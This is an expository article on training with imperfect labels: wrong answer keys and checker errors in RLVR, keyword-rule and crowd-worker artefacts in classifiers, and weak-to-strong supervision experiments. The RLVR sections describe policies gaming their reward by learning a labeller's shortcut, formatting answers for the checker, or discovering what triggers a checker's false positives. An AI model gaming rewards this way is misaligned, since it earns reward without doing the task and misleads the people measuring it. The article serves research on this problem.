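# What a Model Learns When Its Reward Comes from Labels Written by a Heuristic or a Weaker Model

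## Answer keys, rewards and what a policy can learn from them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each question several times, and the program compares each attempt with a stored answer. The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes rewarded attempts more likely. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi trace the name to *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, and credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with making the method popular. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company described training a model this way without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

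The stored answers form the answer key. DeepSeek gave one reward for layout and another, with equal weight, for accuracy. The accuracy reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the key, so anything the model learned in training about right and wrong answers came from the key. People can write a key for a few thousand school problems, but for hundreds of thousands, developers mostly use something cheaper, such as another language model or a rule that extracts answers from web pages. The labeller is whatever produced the key, and each labeller makes its own kinds of mistakes.

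### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. First, the policy samples a group of answers, called rollouts, to the same question. DeepSeek drew 16 per question. Second, a checker gives each rollout a raw reward. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. DeepSeek asked the model to put that answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so the checker could find it. For code, the checker runs the program against stored tests. Third, the algorithm converts the raw rewards into advantages, which measure how each rollout did relative to its group. Fourth, it raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

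The most common recipe for the third step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean replaces a second network that older methods trained to estimate the expected reward for an answer to the question. The same advantage applies to the whole rollout, including the reasoning, so when bad reasoning leads to a rewarded answer, the update makes that reasoning more likely.

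### Who writes the keys

People wrote the first RLVR keys. The training set in *Tulu 3* had about 30,000 prompts, drawn from GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of school and competition problems, and from instructions whose constraints a short function can verify. Human-written keys can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that wrong reference solutions affect 11% of HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming exercises.

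Larger collections start from the web. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, gathered 540,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums. A mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, extracted the problems and final answers from the threads. It found an answer for 190,000 problems and could not extract one for another 90,000. The remaining 260,000 were proof exercises that the model had rewritten as questions with a single answer, so no person had written an answer in the form the key needs. For the 350,000 problems without an extracted answer, almost two thirds of the collection, the key is the most common answer among attempts by two stronger models.

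Moshkov and colleagues used this key to select solutions for supervised training, not to compute rewards. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same idea to reinforcement learning. One model wrote new problems targeting the policy's weaknesses, and a second model, the labeller, answered each problem several times. The researchers kept a problem if at least half of those answers agreed. This produced 40,000 problems for each policy. For policies of up to 7 billion parameters, the labeller had 7 billion parameters.

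*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) uses existing text as the key. The researchers had GPT-5 remove a run of important reasoning steps from a passage, such as one from a science textbook, and write plausible wrong alternatives. The policy must pick the original from the options. This gave them over 0.7 million tasks in mathematics, programming and general science, made from material that earlier datasets had mostly left out because a program could not check it, such as proofs and free-form textbook answers. The key's reliability depends on the quality of the passage and on GPT-5's alternatives being wrong. Some of the forum solutions they used are incomplete, and the coding passages came from solutions written by a teacher model.

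A single training run usually mixes several labellers. The best documented example is Dolci-Think-RL, a dataset of 104,869 prompts used to train *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Domain | Prompts | Standard for a right output | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | Reference answers from public problem collections | A rule that normalises both answers and compares them |
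| Precise instructions | 30,186 | Up to five constraints in the prompt | A function for each constraint |
| Code | 23,110 | Test cases; for just over half the prompts, a model wrote or rewrote them | Running the program |
| General chat | 21,387 | A reference answer for some prompts, none for others | A judge: the model Qwen3 32B, scoring from 0 to 1 |

For the model-written tests, the team also had a model write a solution to each problem. They kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. Checking the solution and the tests against each other catches a careless mistake in one of them, but not a misreading of the problem that both share.

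Developers also borrow heavily from each other's datasets, filtering and rewriting the items. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million RLVR items to 20 original sources. An error in one source can therefore reach many answer keys. Many of the datasets were public but had no clear account of where their contents came from, so someone who downloads a dataset often lacks the key's provenance, the record of which labeller wrote each entry.

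### One question, eight rollouts

Suppose a question reads, "Maria and four friends each bring three apples to a picnic. How many apples are there?" The right answer is 15, but the answer key has 12 because the labeller was a crude rule that multiplies the numbers in the text. Of the policy's eight rollouts, three end in 12, four end in 15 and one ends in 9.

The checker gives a reward of 1 to each of the three rollouts that answered 12 and 0 to the other five, so the group mean is 3/8, or 0.375. When every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean times one minus the mean, here √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each 12 therefore receives an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and every other rollout receives (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The policy gave the correct answer, 15, more often than any other, but the update pushes it away from 15, and each 15 receives the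 same negative advantage as the single 9. If the key had contained 15, the four correct rollouts would have received an advantage of +1 and the other four −1.

Some implementations divide by a slightly different standard deviation, and *Olmo 3* leaves the division out, which gives +0.625 and −0.375. The signs stay the same, but the division matters when a match is rare. If only one of the eight rollouts had ended in 12, its advantage would have been about +2.65, twice the figure above, so GRPO reacts most strongly to the first few times a policy reproduces the key's mistake.

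Suppose instead that the labeller had mistakenly copied a post number from the web page, so that the key is 4127. No rollout ends in 4127, so all eight rewards are 0, their mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The question contributes nothing to the update, and the computing time spent on its eight rollouts is wasted.

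Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, named this distinction. A wrong key entry is an active wrong label if the policy has some probability of producing it, and an inactive wrong label if it has none. Almost no wrong label is strictly inactive, because a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability. In practice, a wrong label counts as active if the wrong answer appears among the rollouts, which is more likely when there are more of them. A wrong answer that the policy gives 5% of the time has about a 34% chance of appearing among eight rollouts and a 56% chance among sixteen. The policy also changes as it trains, so an inactive label can become active, or the reverse.

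Supervised training lacks this protection because it directly raises the probability of the labelled answer, whether or not the model would ever have produced it, so every wrong label affects the model. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the labelled answer, ordinary supervised training raises the internal score that sets *p* with strength 1 − *p*, while plain reward maximisation does so with strength *p*(1 − *p*). For an answer the model gives one time in a hundred, these strengths are 0.99 and 0.0099. GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases the second figure to about 0.1 in a large group, still only a tenth of the supervised figure. A labeller's implausible mistakes are therefore far more dangerous in supervised training than in RLVR, while its plausible ones are a problem in both. Yang and colleagues tested the two kinds of wrong label separately, and their results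 are discussed with the other experiments on mathematics keys.

Most recipes drop questions on which every rollout gets the same reward, because they waste computing time. The *Olmo 3* team removed such groups of rollouts during training, and Liang and colleagues kept only problems on which the policy's score against the key fell within a middle range, for example 25% to 75%. A filter like that removes nearly all the inactive wrong labels, because the policy scores zero on them. But it keeps an active wrong label that the policy matches three times in eight, because that looks like a usefully difficult problem. The filtered key has fewer errors, but the policy can learn from those that remain.

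Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) used a rule with a similar effect in *Nemotron-Math*. They compared each forum answer with 16 solutions from a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b. If at least one solution agreed, they kept the forum answer. Otherwise, they replaced it with the model's most common answer. When they inspected the replaced forum answers by hand, most looked noisy or incomplete. That is good evidence for the replacements, but not about the wrong forum answers that survived, which are the ones gpt-oss-120b sometimes gives too. The dataset was again for supervised training, but a similar model trained by reinforcement learning on the same answer key would sometimes give most of those wrong answers and be rewarded for them.

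### False positives, false negatives and J

A false positive is a reward given for a wrong output, and a false negative is a reward withheld from a right one. The apple question produced three false positives, for the answers of 12, and four false negatives, for the answers of 15.

Gupta and Joshi list three sources of such errors besides the answer key: the step that extracts the answer from the rollout, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy tamper with the checker. A checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", even though the two are equal. They also found that different types of checkers tend to err in different directions. On MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6%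 of wrong ones.

A single number, which statisticians know as Youden's index, combines the two rates:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

For the rule-based checker, J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 ≈ 0.90. For the language model, J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 ≈ 0.50. J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. With the language model as checker, right answers receive 0.838 on average and wrong answers 0.336, a difference of about 0.50. Since GRPO subtracts the group mean, this difference sets the direction of the policy's update. J = 1 means the reward is always correct, J = 0 means right and wrong answers get the same average reward, and a negative J means wrong answers get more. Rad and colleagues derive from the sign of J whether training should help or harm. The experiments on wrong mathematics keys are also relevant to judging this prediction.

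An average J can hide questions with a negative J, though. On the apple question, the checker rejected every right answer and rewarded three of the four wrong ones, so J for that question was 1 − 0.75 − 1 = −0.75. With 4127 in the key, the false-positive rate falls to zero and J is 0. If a question has only one right answer, a wrong key entry always gives it a J of zero or below, and J is below zero when the entry is active. Yet if a tenth of the questions in a dataset were as bad as the apple question and the rest had J = 1, the average J would still be high, at 0.825.

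The average does not show the pattern of the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions that the field has started to adopt. An error is random if the chance of a mistaken reward depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, and not on the question or anything else about the output. The standard example is flipping one reward in ten at random. An error is systematic if its chance also depends on some property of the question or output, as when a checker accepts anything containing a certain word. The rates of random error stay constant throughout training, because the policy can do nothing to attract or avoid the errors. The rates of systematic error can change, and a tiny false-positive rate can climb towards 100% as the policy discovers what triggers the false positives. Egashira and colleagues also planted both kinds of error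 in a checker, and those experiments belong in the discussion of fixed-rule checkers.

By this definition a wrong key entry is never quite random, because even if chance decided which entries are wrong, each one gives the same wrong answer every time its question comes up. What the policy can learn still depends heavily on whether the wrong entries have anything in common. It can at most memorise scattered typing errors one by one, but if the wrong entries all come from multiplying the numbers in the text, it can learn that one habit, earn the reward on all of them, and apply the habit to questions it has never seen.

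### The task, the shortcut or nothing

Suppose the multiplying rule labels a large collection of word problems and is right on 80% of them. It is right about "Four friends each bring three apples" but wrong once Maria joins them. A policy trained on this key might learn to solve word problems, including those like Maria's that the key gets wrong, because the correct labels outweigh the rest. It might instead learn the labeller's shortcut and multiply whatever numbers it sees. Or it might learn nothing about word problems and still earn more reward, for example by learning to put its final answer where the checker extracts it. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting answers can alone change scores on MATH by up to 10 percentage points. Real policies can also learn the task for some types of question and the shortcut for others.

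Measuring accuracy on questions held back from training does not show which of these happened if the same labeller wrote the key for those questions. When the key is right on 80% of them, a policy that solves every problem correctly scores 80%, while one that copies the labeller's rule scores 100%. A policy that scores 80% could be right on every question, if it departs from the key exactly where the key is wrong, or on only 60%, if it repeats all of the key's mistakes and adds as many of its own. Collecting more questions from the same labeller does not narrow that range.

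Egashira and colleagues deal with this by tracking both the average reward that the imperfect checker gives, which the policy is trained on, and the true reward that a faultless checker with a correct key would have given. Only the true reward shows whether the policy has learned the task. Computing it requires a correct answer for every question, which developers usually lack when they resort to labels from a heuristic or a weaker model. Egashira and colleagues therefore chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can work out exactly.

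Outside the laboratory, the usual substitute is a public benchmark whose answer key comes from another source. This is an improvement, but it has two weaknesses. First, the benchmark is sometimes less independent of the training data than it appears. Huang and colleagues compared RLVR datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 training items that closely matched benchmark questions. Second, the benchmark also needs a checker. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that benchmark accuracy depends on how the checker is configured, which publications rarely state. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

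Even with a perfect key and a perfect checker, most test questions give little evidence of whether a policy has learned the shortcut. On "Four friends each bring three apples", a policy that understands the question and one that just multiplies the numbers both answer 12. Their answers differ only on questions where the labeller is wrong. A random sample of 100 questions from the collection above would contain about 20 of these, or about two if the labeller were right 98% of the time. To find out what the policy learned, an experimenter has to search for such questions or write them.

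## Labels from keyword rules: classifiers that learned the keyword

Developers trained models on labels from simple rules long before RLVR. In the 2010s the usual model was a classifier, which sorts texts into a few classes, such as spam or not spam. Training was supervised, so even inactive wrong labels affected the model. Researchers mostly used public datasets that already had human labels, so they could hide those labels during training and use them afterwards to check what the classifier had learned.

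### Votes that look independent

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) gave the approach its standard form. An expert writes labelling functions, short programs that each assign a class to an example or abstain, instead of labelling examples one at a time. One function might label any message containing the word "prize" as spam and abstain on the rest. Because the functions overlap and contradict each other, a label model combines their outputs into a probability for each class, and a classifier trains on those probabilities. At a hackathon, a handful of bioinformatics researchers wrote such functions for tagging diseases in text. In under eight hours, they had a model whose F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within 10 points of that of a model trained on hand-made labels.

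The simplest label model assumes that each function has a fixed accuracy and that the functions err independently given the true class. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and three functions with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 label a message spam, spam and not spam, respectively. If the message is spam, the probability of these labels is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224. If it is not, the probability is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the message is spam is therefore 0.224/(0.224 + 0.036), or about 0.86. A fourth function that abstained would not change this result, because the model assumes that a function abstains equally often on both classes.

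Now suppose the second function copies the first function's vote five times in six and reverses it at random otherwise. It is still right 70% of the time, but it adds no information, so only the first and third votes are evidence. They give 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for spam and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for not spam, so the probability of spam is about 0.73. A label model that assumes independence still gives 0.86, because it counts the copied vote as separate evidence.

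The problem gets worse when nobody knows the accuracies, which is the normal case. Ratner and colleagues estimate them without true labels, by searching for the accuracies that best explain the votes on a large unlabelled collection. This works with three independent functions that never abstain. Suppose the first and second agree on 62% of messages, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. If every function beats chance, only accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 produce those rates. When the second function copies the first, their agreement rises to 83% and the other two rates stay the same. The best-fitting accuracies are then 1.00, 0.83 and 0.56. Because the first function's estimated accuracy is now 1.00, the label model gives our message a spam probability of 1.

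Ratner and colleagues noticed that experts often write functions that depend on each other. They let the expert declare these dependencies, for example that two functions are similar or that one corrects another. On the disease task, such declarations raised F1 by 2.3 points. But the expert has to notice the dependency first. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) describes some methods that assume independent votes and others that model additional dependencies.

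*Adversarial Label Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2018) gives the example of a developer using obesity as a rough label for diabetes. A model trained on that label will learn to detect obesity. Adding high blood pressure as a second indicator helps less than it seems to, because the two are correlated and can be wrong about the same patients. In an experiment on fetal heart recordings, Arachie and Huang combined one good signal with more and more copies of a bad one, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the average vote fell steadily. The accuracy of their own method stayed roughly level, because it trains against the worst labelling that the signals' known error rates allow, and extra copies make little difference to that. But in their main comparison on the same recordings, their method reached only 80% accuracy, against 94% for simple averaging.

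### The seed-word experiment

Weighing the rules' votes well does not help if the classifier learns the rules themselves. Ratner and colleagues prove that their final classifier can learn roughly as efficiently as one trained on true labels, but the proof assumes that once the votes are known, the rest of the text carries no further information about the true class. Keyword rules usually break this assumption. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, give an example where the rest of the text carries nearly all the information about the class. A post complaining about pointless options on cars mentions power windows. Because "windows" is a keyword for the class Computer, the rule labels the post Computer, although everything else in it is about driving. Another post, about a "circuit judge" who limits an abortion protest, is labeled Science because it contains the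 word "circuit".

Dong and colleagues studied the simplest keyword rule. A person lists a few seed words for each class, and a document gets the class whose seed words appear in it most often. Documents without seed words get no label. Between 11% and 32% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

A common remedy is to train a classifier on all the labels, keep the ones it is most confident about, and train again on those. This should work if the classifier has learned the task, because it will be less confident in a Computer label on a post about cars. But a classifier that has learned the seed words will be as confident in that label as in any other. Dong and colleagues found that the classifier's confidence was a poor guide to which labels were right.

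They then ran a control to find out why. They took the same documents with their true labels and introduced the same number of errors, with the same rates of confusion between each pair of classes, but chose at random which documents to mislabel. A classifier trained on these labels was far better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Since the amount of error was the same, the difference must come from the link between the errors and the text. In the terms used for rewards, the errors from the seed words are systematic, so the classifier could learn them.

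To fix this, they deleted from each document the seed words of its assigned class, trained a BERT classifier (a small pretrained language model) on the remaining text, and kept the half of the labels it was most confident in. The final classifier started from that half and then labelled more documents itself over five rounds. They also tried deleting random words, for cases where the list of seed words is unavailable. The table below shows results for five of their six datasets. Its last three columns give micro-F1, which here equals the percentage of documents classified correctly. The last column is an ideal case in which the researchers used the true labels to find and discard every wrong label.

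| Dataset | Classes | Labelled documents | Wrong labels | Seed words deleted | Random words deleted | Only right labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 32,359 | 16.3% | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, broad classes | 5 | 7,671 | 12.5% | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| New York Times, broad classes | 5 | 9,460 | 11.5% | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, fine classes | 17 | 10,455 | 25.7% | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
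| New York Times, fine classes | 26 | 8,229 | 31.8% | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |

On 20 Newsgroups with broad classes, training on all the labels gave 80.1%, so deleting the seed words recovered about 60% of the gap to the ideal. The gain was largest on the fine New York Times classes, where deletion beat ordinary selection by confidence by about 40 points. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since a more elaborate method, ClassKG, still scored higher on four of these five datasets. But ClassKG builds a graph of keywords, while deleting seed words from the training text takes a few lines of code.

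Random deletion sounds destructive, and the best rates are very high, around 90% or more. It works because a document usually has one or two seed words and many other words that point to its true class. Let *p* be the share of words deleted, *s* the number of seed words and *c* the number of other informative words. The chance that every seed word disappears while at least one informative word survives is

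pˢ × (1 − pᶜ)

and it is highest when p = (s/(s + c))^(1/c). For a typical AGNews item, Dong and colleagues put *s* at 1 and *c* at 27, which gives a best deletion rate of 88% and a chance of about 85%. For the longer posts in 20 Newsgroups, *c* is about 140, the best rate is 97% and the chance is 96%. They count every word as informative except stop words such as "the", which is surely too many, but the formula is not very sensitive to *c* when documents are long.

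Deleting words also makes it harder for a classifier to memorise its training set, so some of the gain could have nothing to do with seed words. Dong and colleagues tested this on the two versions of 20 Newsgroups by deleting words at random but keeping the seed words. The results were much worse, even though this spares only a word or two per document. When they removed all the seed words first, further random deletion added only a little, so most of the benefit came from removing the seed words.

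Random deletion depends on the shortcut being a word. Dong and colleagues also tried it with X-Class, which assigns labels by comparing a language model's internal representations of documents and class names, and saw no significant improvement. They suggest this is because X-Class does not match seed words, so its bias does not come from a small set of words. Random deletion may therefore not help clean up labels written by a model.

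### Artefacts from human labellers

People who write examples in bulk also rely on rules of thumb. The best-known case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that must be true given the premise (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that must be false (contradiction).

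The right label depends on both sentences, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common class. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained such a classifier on counts of words and word pairs in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common class would get 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later and more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common class.

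The workers' habits explain most of this. To write a contradiction, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "no". For a neutral sentence they added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. For an entailment they replaced details with general words such as "animal" or "outdoors", both of which appear in the example in their instructions. Such patterns are called annotation artefacts. Unlike the seed-word errors, they can occur even when every label is correct, since a sentence with "nobody" does contradict many premises. Checking the labels one by one would not reveal the problem, which is in the examples the workers chose to write.

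The hypothesis-only classifier is an example of a partial-input baseline. To run one, an experimenter removes a part of the input that the task requires, trains a model on the remainder and compares its score with that of always guessing the commonest class. A clear lead means that the labels can be predicted without doing the task. The test is cheap and needs no corrected labels. It is also common for datasets to fail it: according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found hypothesis-only models beating the commonest class in six of ten inference datasets. (The section on auditing takes up its use on reward data.)

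Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a hypothesis-only model cannot find an artefact that involves both sentences. In SNLI, for example, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of other examples, presumably because workers often just deleted words from the premise. Failing the test shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model with access to the whole input uses it.

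To see how far full models relied on the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. I think the score on the hard questions also matters, because the hypothesis-only classifier gets all of them wrong by construction. A model that gets 72.7% of them right must be making considerable use of the premise, so these models had learned the task as well as the shortcut.

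Removing the easy examples from the training set may not help. If a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a false clue that a sentence is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artefacts across the classes instead.

Individual workers also leave recognisable patterns in the examples they write. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One person had written 24% of the OpenBookQA examples, and a model could recognise that person's questions fairly reliably from the text alone. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower when the test questions came from people who had written none of the training data than when the data was split at random.

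Those people may have just written harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set. If the questions were just hard, the added examples should have made little difference, but accuracy on both question sets rose by 10 to 20 points. On MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, accuracy hardly changed. The bias was therefore clear only in the two datasets where a few people had written most of the examples. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets. For the same reason, the source of the reward labels should not also supply the test of what a policy learned from them.

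### The value of a few clean labels

Keyword labels may not be worth having. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Weaker Than You Think* that methods for learning from such labels usually relied on thousands of clean, human-checked labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. On eight datasets, no method clearly beat the rules' own labels without these clean labels. When clean labels are available, training on them directly works better. On most of the datasets, about 10 per class were enough to beat a leading method that also had the full set of rule-made labels. With 50 per class, training first on the rule-made labels improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

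They also trained RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on about 100 billion words, on rule-made labels and tested it against both the rules' labels and the true ones throughout training. Early on, it was more accurate than the rules. Later, its predictions moved towards the rules' labels and it lost that advantage. Versions pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words fitted the rules' mistakes sooner and struggled to exceed the rules' accuracy at any point. So a well-pretrained model can learn the task first and the shortcut afterwards. The result then depends on when training stops, and a developer without clean labels has no good way to choose that point.

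Clean labels that contradict the rules are the most informative for training, as they are for testing. Zhu and colleagues took classifiers already trained on rule-made labels and trained them further on small clean sets, varying how often the clean labels agreed with the rules. Performance was best when about half agreed and dropped substantially when more than 70% did.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the datasets had been too easy. They reproduced the earlier result, finding that training on fewer than 200 clean labels matched the best use of the rules on four of six old datasets. They then tried harder tasks. The rules still helped after 1,000 clean labels on Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types and has 209 keyword functions, and on a set of product reviews in 31 categories. The two papers disagree less than their titles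 suggest, because Zhu and colleagues count labels per class while Zhang and colleagues count the total. On Banking77, 1,000 labels is about 13 per class.

I find their result on ChemProt, a dataset of relations between chemicals and proteins, more convincing because the task stayed the same and only the rules changed. With advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, they rewrote some of the rules, for example to account for the distance between the two names in the text. The precision of the combined labels rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and the number of clean labels needed to match them on F1 rose from about 800 to about 1,600. Weighting the votes mattered much less. A plain majority vote matched or beat most label models that estimate each rule's accuracy, including Snorkel, the system that grew out of data programming.

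### Rules written by language models

A developer can now describe a task to a language model and get back labelling functions, short programs that label any number of documents at almost no further cost. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares two earlier systems of this kind, Alchemist and DataSculpt, with its own on eleven datasets. It describes the earlier systems' rules as often shallow, relying on single words or local patterns, much like the seed words people used to pick.

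Writing more of these rules did not make up for their poor quality. On financial texts, DataSculpt's 185 rules produced labels with an F1 of 0.44, while Alchemist's 15 reached 0.57. On Yelp reviews, labeled positive or negative, DataSculpt's 78 rules scored 0.39, below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing. One possible reason is that rules written by a single model tend to share its mistakes, a problem that also arises with model judges.

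The new system, EXPONA, did better on both, with 0.62 and 0.87. It still has GPT-4.1 write keyword rules, but adds small classifiers trained on word frequencies and on BERT's representations of the text. It drops any rule or classifier much less accurate than the best of its kind. Both the added classifiers and this filter need hand-labelled examples, from 18 on the smallest dataset to 1,800 on the largest, so some of the improvement probably comes from clean labels rather than better rules.

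## Labels from a weaker model: the weak-to-strong experiments

A language model can also label the examples instead of writing rules. Its mistakes are harder to identify than a keyword rule's because they come from whatever the model failed to learn, and a developer cannot remove them by deleting a few words. Cost is one reason to study such labels. AI safety researchers also study them because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can experiment with a version of that problem now by having a weak model teach a strong one.

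### Supervisor, student and ceiling

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI designed the experiment that most later work follows. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of half a dataset. Its predictions on the other half are the weak labels. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the larger model on true labels. The performance of this ceiling model is a rough estimate of how well the student could have done with a perfect labeller.

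Weak-to-strong generalisation means that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measure its extent by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student matches its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling model. PGR is negative if the student is worse than its supervisor.

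All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The team tried three kinds of task. The first was answering yes/no questions, which the team made from 22 public text datasets on subjects from ethics to science. The weak label was the supervisor's probability of "yes". The second was finding the best next move in chess puzzles, and the weak label was the supervisor's top choice. The third was predicting which of two replies a person preferred, which is the reward modelling task behind ChatGPT.

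| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Above 20% even for the widest gaps in size, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size | PGR falls | Training a chain of models, each labelling data for the next size up |
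| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | First training the student on the replies without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, but by the least on reward modelling, the task closest to the subject here.

PGR also omits a useful comparison with the student before fine-tuning. On chess, some students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Such a student can still have a positive PGR because its supervisor was even worse. On seven of the text tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on true labels. These models already had most of the knowledge they needed, so the weak labels mainly had to indicate which task to perform.

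### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards the weak label on every example, right or wrong. The confidence loss adds a pull towards the student's own current prediction. The algorithm first rounds the student's probability of "yes" to 0 or 1. It sets the cutoff so that exactly half of each batch becomes "yes", which suits datasets with equal numbers of both answers and stops the student from giving the same answer to everything. It then trains the student towards a mixture:

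target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded student prediction

The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student gives it 0.2, and the cutoff is 0.5. At the start the target is 0.7, so training moves the student towards the supervisor. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training moves the student slightly further away from the supervisor. At that point, even a weak label of 1 would give a target of 0.25. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early on, and later training reinforces what the student has learned from them.

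That helps only if the student has learned something good from them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen-14B as the student and either GPT-2 or the stronger Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, plain fine-tuning | Student, confidence loss | Ceiling |
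|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (questions on a passage) | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 89.7 |

On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, plain fine-tuning recovered only 4% of the gap, and adding the confidence loss lowered that to −11%. The student had probably learned so little from the labels that the loss mostly reinforced its mistakes. With the better supervisor, the same loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%. Lang and colleagues got better results on all three datasets by training the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and using its answer as the label only when it was probably correct. But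 training it to predict this requires true labels from another dataset.

### Agreement on the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, because accuracy alone does not show whether a student has copied its supervisor's mistakes. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In those cases the students must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors, because the two can agree on correct answers only as often as the supervisor is right.

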